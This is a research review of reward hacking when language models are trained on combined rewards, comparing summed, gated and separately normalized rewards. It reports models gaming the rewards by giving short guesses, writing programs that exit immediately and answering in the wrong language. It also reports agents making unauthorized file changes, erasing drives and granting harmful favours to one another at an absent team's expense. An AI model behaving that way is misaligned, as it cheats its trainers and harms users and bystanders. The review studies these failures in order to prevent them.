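Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, guessing is worth 0.19 and working out the answer is worth 0.83, so the equal sum has led the model to the wrong choice. But the fault is in the equal weights, and the obvious fix is to use 0.9 and 0.1 in the reward.

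On hard problems, GRPO can undo the effect of giving brevity a small weight. If no answer in a group is correct, the only rewards are 0.1 for short answers and 0 for long ones. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the 0.1, so the short answers get the same advantage as they would if brevity had a weight of 1. This trains the model to be brief on the problems where it most needs to reason.

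### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' solution is a gate. One reward serves as the *anchor*, and the other counts only if the model has earned the anchor:

reward = anchor × (1 + λ × other reward) / (1 + λ)

When λ is 1, a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and a correct short answer scores 1. Li and colleagues prove that, under this scoring rule, GRPO's average update leads the model to work the problem out whenever λ and ρ are both positive.

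They tested this on Qwen3-4B with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| The lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
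| Limit with an adjustable multiplier | 0.222 | 9 |
| Each reward normalized separately | 0.217 | 9 |
| Gated on correctness | 0.581 | 175 |

Taking the lowest of several rewards is one of the defences that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. This method gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the model still ended up guessing. This is probably because a full solution of more than 200 tokens also got no reward, while a lucky guess got the whole reward. The gate avoids this problem by giving half the reward for a correct answer of any length.

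The results are strong evidence against relying on separate rewards alone. The adjustable multiplier and separate normalization both kept the two rewards apart during training, and both failed as badly as summing them. The gate, an ordinary scalar reward calculated from the same two readings, succeeded because it combined them by a better rule.

A small fixed weight worked in some cases. Li and colleagues also trained models with a deliberately flawed reward for giving a negative final answer, though only about 5% of problems have one. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward, Qwen3-4B still scored 0.616, close to its score when trained on correctness alone. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040 and gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. Testing the weight only on Qwen3-4B would not have shown that it would fail on Qwen3-1.7B.

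The gate also worked for programming. Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for passing tests and for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Training on the sum of the two rewards mostly produced programs that exited immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 with the gate.

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward that changes the model's output least. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut pulls the model towards strange new behaviour, such as always giving the same answer. This method chose correctness in every comparison they ran. It is a sensible check for shortcuts, but they acknowledge that a reward that changes the model only a little may still be the wrong one. The brevity, speed and negative-number rewards were artificial, so the tests show how badly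 summing the rewards can fail, but not how often it fails in commercial training.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are added together, the one whose scores vary more dominates the sum. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. MO-GRPO instead calculates an advantage for each reward and adds those up, which makes both correlations 0.71.

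Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When asked for easily readable Japanese, one model replied in simple English, which scored 0.99 on the readability formula. When translating into Chinese, a version of Llama failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of outputs before training, 68.7% after training with GRPO, and 5.6% after training with MO-GRPO.

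Ichihara and colleagues got even better results with a simpler fix, a large penalty for writing in the wrong language. With the penalty, GRPO's failure rate fell to 1.2%, and the share of its translations that an AI judge preferred to the untrained model's rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, about the same as for MO-GRPO without the penalty. The original rewards had left out something everyone wanted, output in the right language, and summing the rewards worked once it was included.

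MO-GRPO's advantage came mostly from putting the rewards on a suitable scale. Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each reward's average and spread before training and kept those figures fixed. This amounts to a weighted sum with fixed weights, and it prevented the hacking almost as well. But they warn that the right figures differ between datasets.

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues propose, also normalizes each reward before adding them together. They point out that GRPO discards information even when rewards have the same scale. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each answer can earn two rewards of 1. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO doubles the advantages in the second case, so the model learns more from an answer that earns both rewards.

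In Liu and colleagues' tests, GDPO usually beat GRPO by a few points. A small DeepSeek model trained to keep its solutions under 4,000 tokens solved 29.4% of problems from a difficult maths competition after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before training, it solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. With both methods, the model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first.

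Separate normalization therefore doesn't stop a model from pursuing the easier reward first. Liu and colleagues found that, in a larger model, cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 made little difference, while cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the same competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

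This explains why MO-GRPO helped with translation but failed in Li and colleagues' tests. In translation, one reward dominated the other because its scores varied more, and normalization corrects that. In Li and colleagues' tests, training favored brevity because it was easier to achieve, which normalization doesn't change.

Normalization would also hide the absolute size of a harm. If one answer in a group of eight does damage and the other seven do none, the harmful answer gets the same normalized harm score whether the damage is 10 units or 10,000. A designer who cares about severity would have to account for it in some other way. Ichihara and colleagues also warn against giving every reward equal influence when one is for safety and another for style.

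### If one of the rewards is for avoiding harm

The rewards in these experiments measure qualities such as correctness, format, length and speed. None measures damage to a third party, so applying the results to externalities is an inference.

Suppose an agent that edits files earns one point for finishing its task and another for leaving other people's files alone. The table compares the sum with two versions of the gate, both with λ = 1.

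| Outcome | Sum | Gated on the task | Gated on leaving files alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes, no damage | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Finishes, deletes a colleague's file | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fails, deletes a colleague's file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives the same score for finishing the task by deleting a colleague's file as for doing nothing. Li and colleagues' theorem suggests that training would favour whichever is easier. Doing nothing never damages anything, so a weak agent trained on the sum might learn to do nothing. A capable agent may find the task easy and taking care hard, which would make it more likely to delete the file.

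Gating on task success, as Li and colleagues did with correctness, would be a mistake here, because an agent that was going to fail anyway would lose nothing by also deleting a file. Gating on leaving files alone ranks the outcomes more sensibly, but the designer would probably have to choose that anchor by hand, since a model trained only to avoid damage could learn to do nothing, and the test for choosing an anchor is meant to reject such shortcuts.

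Even this gate doesn't put safety strictly first. Suppose every attempt either finishes cleanly or deletes a file. With λ at 1, doing nothing scores 0.5, so the agent should try whenever its chance of finishing cleanly is above 50%. With λ at 9, doing nothing scores 0.1, so the agent should try even with an 85% chance of deleting the file. λ therefore sets how much risk to the colleague the agent should accept to get the task done.

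### Showing a model its separate scores

A developer can also put the scores in the prompt and let the model decide what to do about them, without any further training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tried this in four simple text simulations:

- harvesting a resource that regrows faster if the model leaves more of it;
- keeping one quantity near a target while it fluctuates at random;
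- keeping two such quantities near their targets;
- dividing ten units a turn between two goals, each with diminishing returns.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps each. After every step, the model received a separate score for each objective but never a total. The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that the model neglected an objective because it lacked information about it.

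Both models usually met the target when there was only one. With two objectives, they often started well and then drifted into maximizing one of them. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to a quantity that was already above its target of 100 and finished nearly 11,000 units too high.

In one run with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its units between the two goals, but from the eleventh step it put all ten of its units per step into the first. By the end the totals were 1,076 and 154. The last ten units earned 0.94 points, but would have earned 6.3 on the second goal. The model kept to the first goal even though it could also see a penalty of 460 points a step for the imbalance. Telling the models in advance that they needed to balance the goals helped, but some runs still failed.

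These runs show that separate scores don't guarantee a balanced choice. Some runs went well throughout, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected runs and no overall failure rates, so we can't tell how often the models fail. They also didn't test the same models with a single total, so separate scores may have helped, hurt or made no difference. Both models are well behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence about agents in use today.

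Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have been copying their own recent moves instead of responding to the scores. Training on summed rewards may also have taught them that one large gain can replace everything else. If so, training with concave functions might help. The runs can't show which explanation is right.

### Separate scores for side effects

Most recent tests that measure an agent's side effects separately from its task success do so after the agent has finished. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a program compares every change the agent made with a list of changes the user authorized. The agent never sees the result, so the test detects unauthorized changes without discouraging them.

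In 7.6% of all runs, an unauthorized change reached someone outside the user's workspace, for example as an email to a customer. These are the clearest externalities in the test. The instructions required every model to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, the model made a change without asking.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) uses two AI judges, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for whether it did harm. Under the first judge's instructions, an extra, unrequested action doesn't cancel completed work. This keeps a harmful success from being recorded as a failure or as a harmless success, but it is again a method for grading agents, not for training them.

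Outside such tests, somebody has to notice the harm before anyone can score it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on, and some agents erased whole drives or home directories. The review concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what the agents' commands do to files. For the same reason, a separate reward for file damage would often be wrong.

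*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. In its own training experiments, no version of the agent learned to ask which contact the user meant when the name was ambiguous.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team, and found that separate information about harm changed their behaviour. A penalty for harmful favours made the agents safer, but partly by making them less willing to help at all. The researchers then tested an automatic check that reported downstream errors. Harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 25.5% when the check listed the files edited before the errors appeared, and to 20.7% when it identified the exact code responsible. The rate at which agents granted favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5% with the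 first version of the check and to 87% with the second.

This is the closest of these tests to an externality, because a favour between two others harms the absent team. It is good evidence that agents can do less harm without doing less work if they find out what damage they have caused. But the check gave them more information than a penalty does. An agent can learn from a lower score that something went wrong, but with the check it could also find the line of code that broke the other team's tests, fix it, and still grant the favour.
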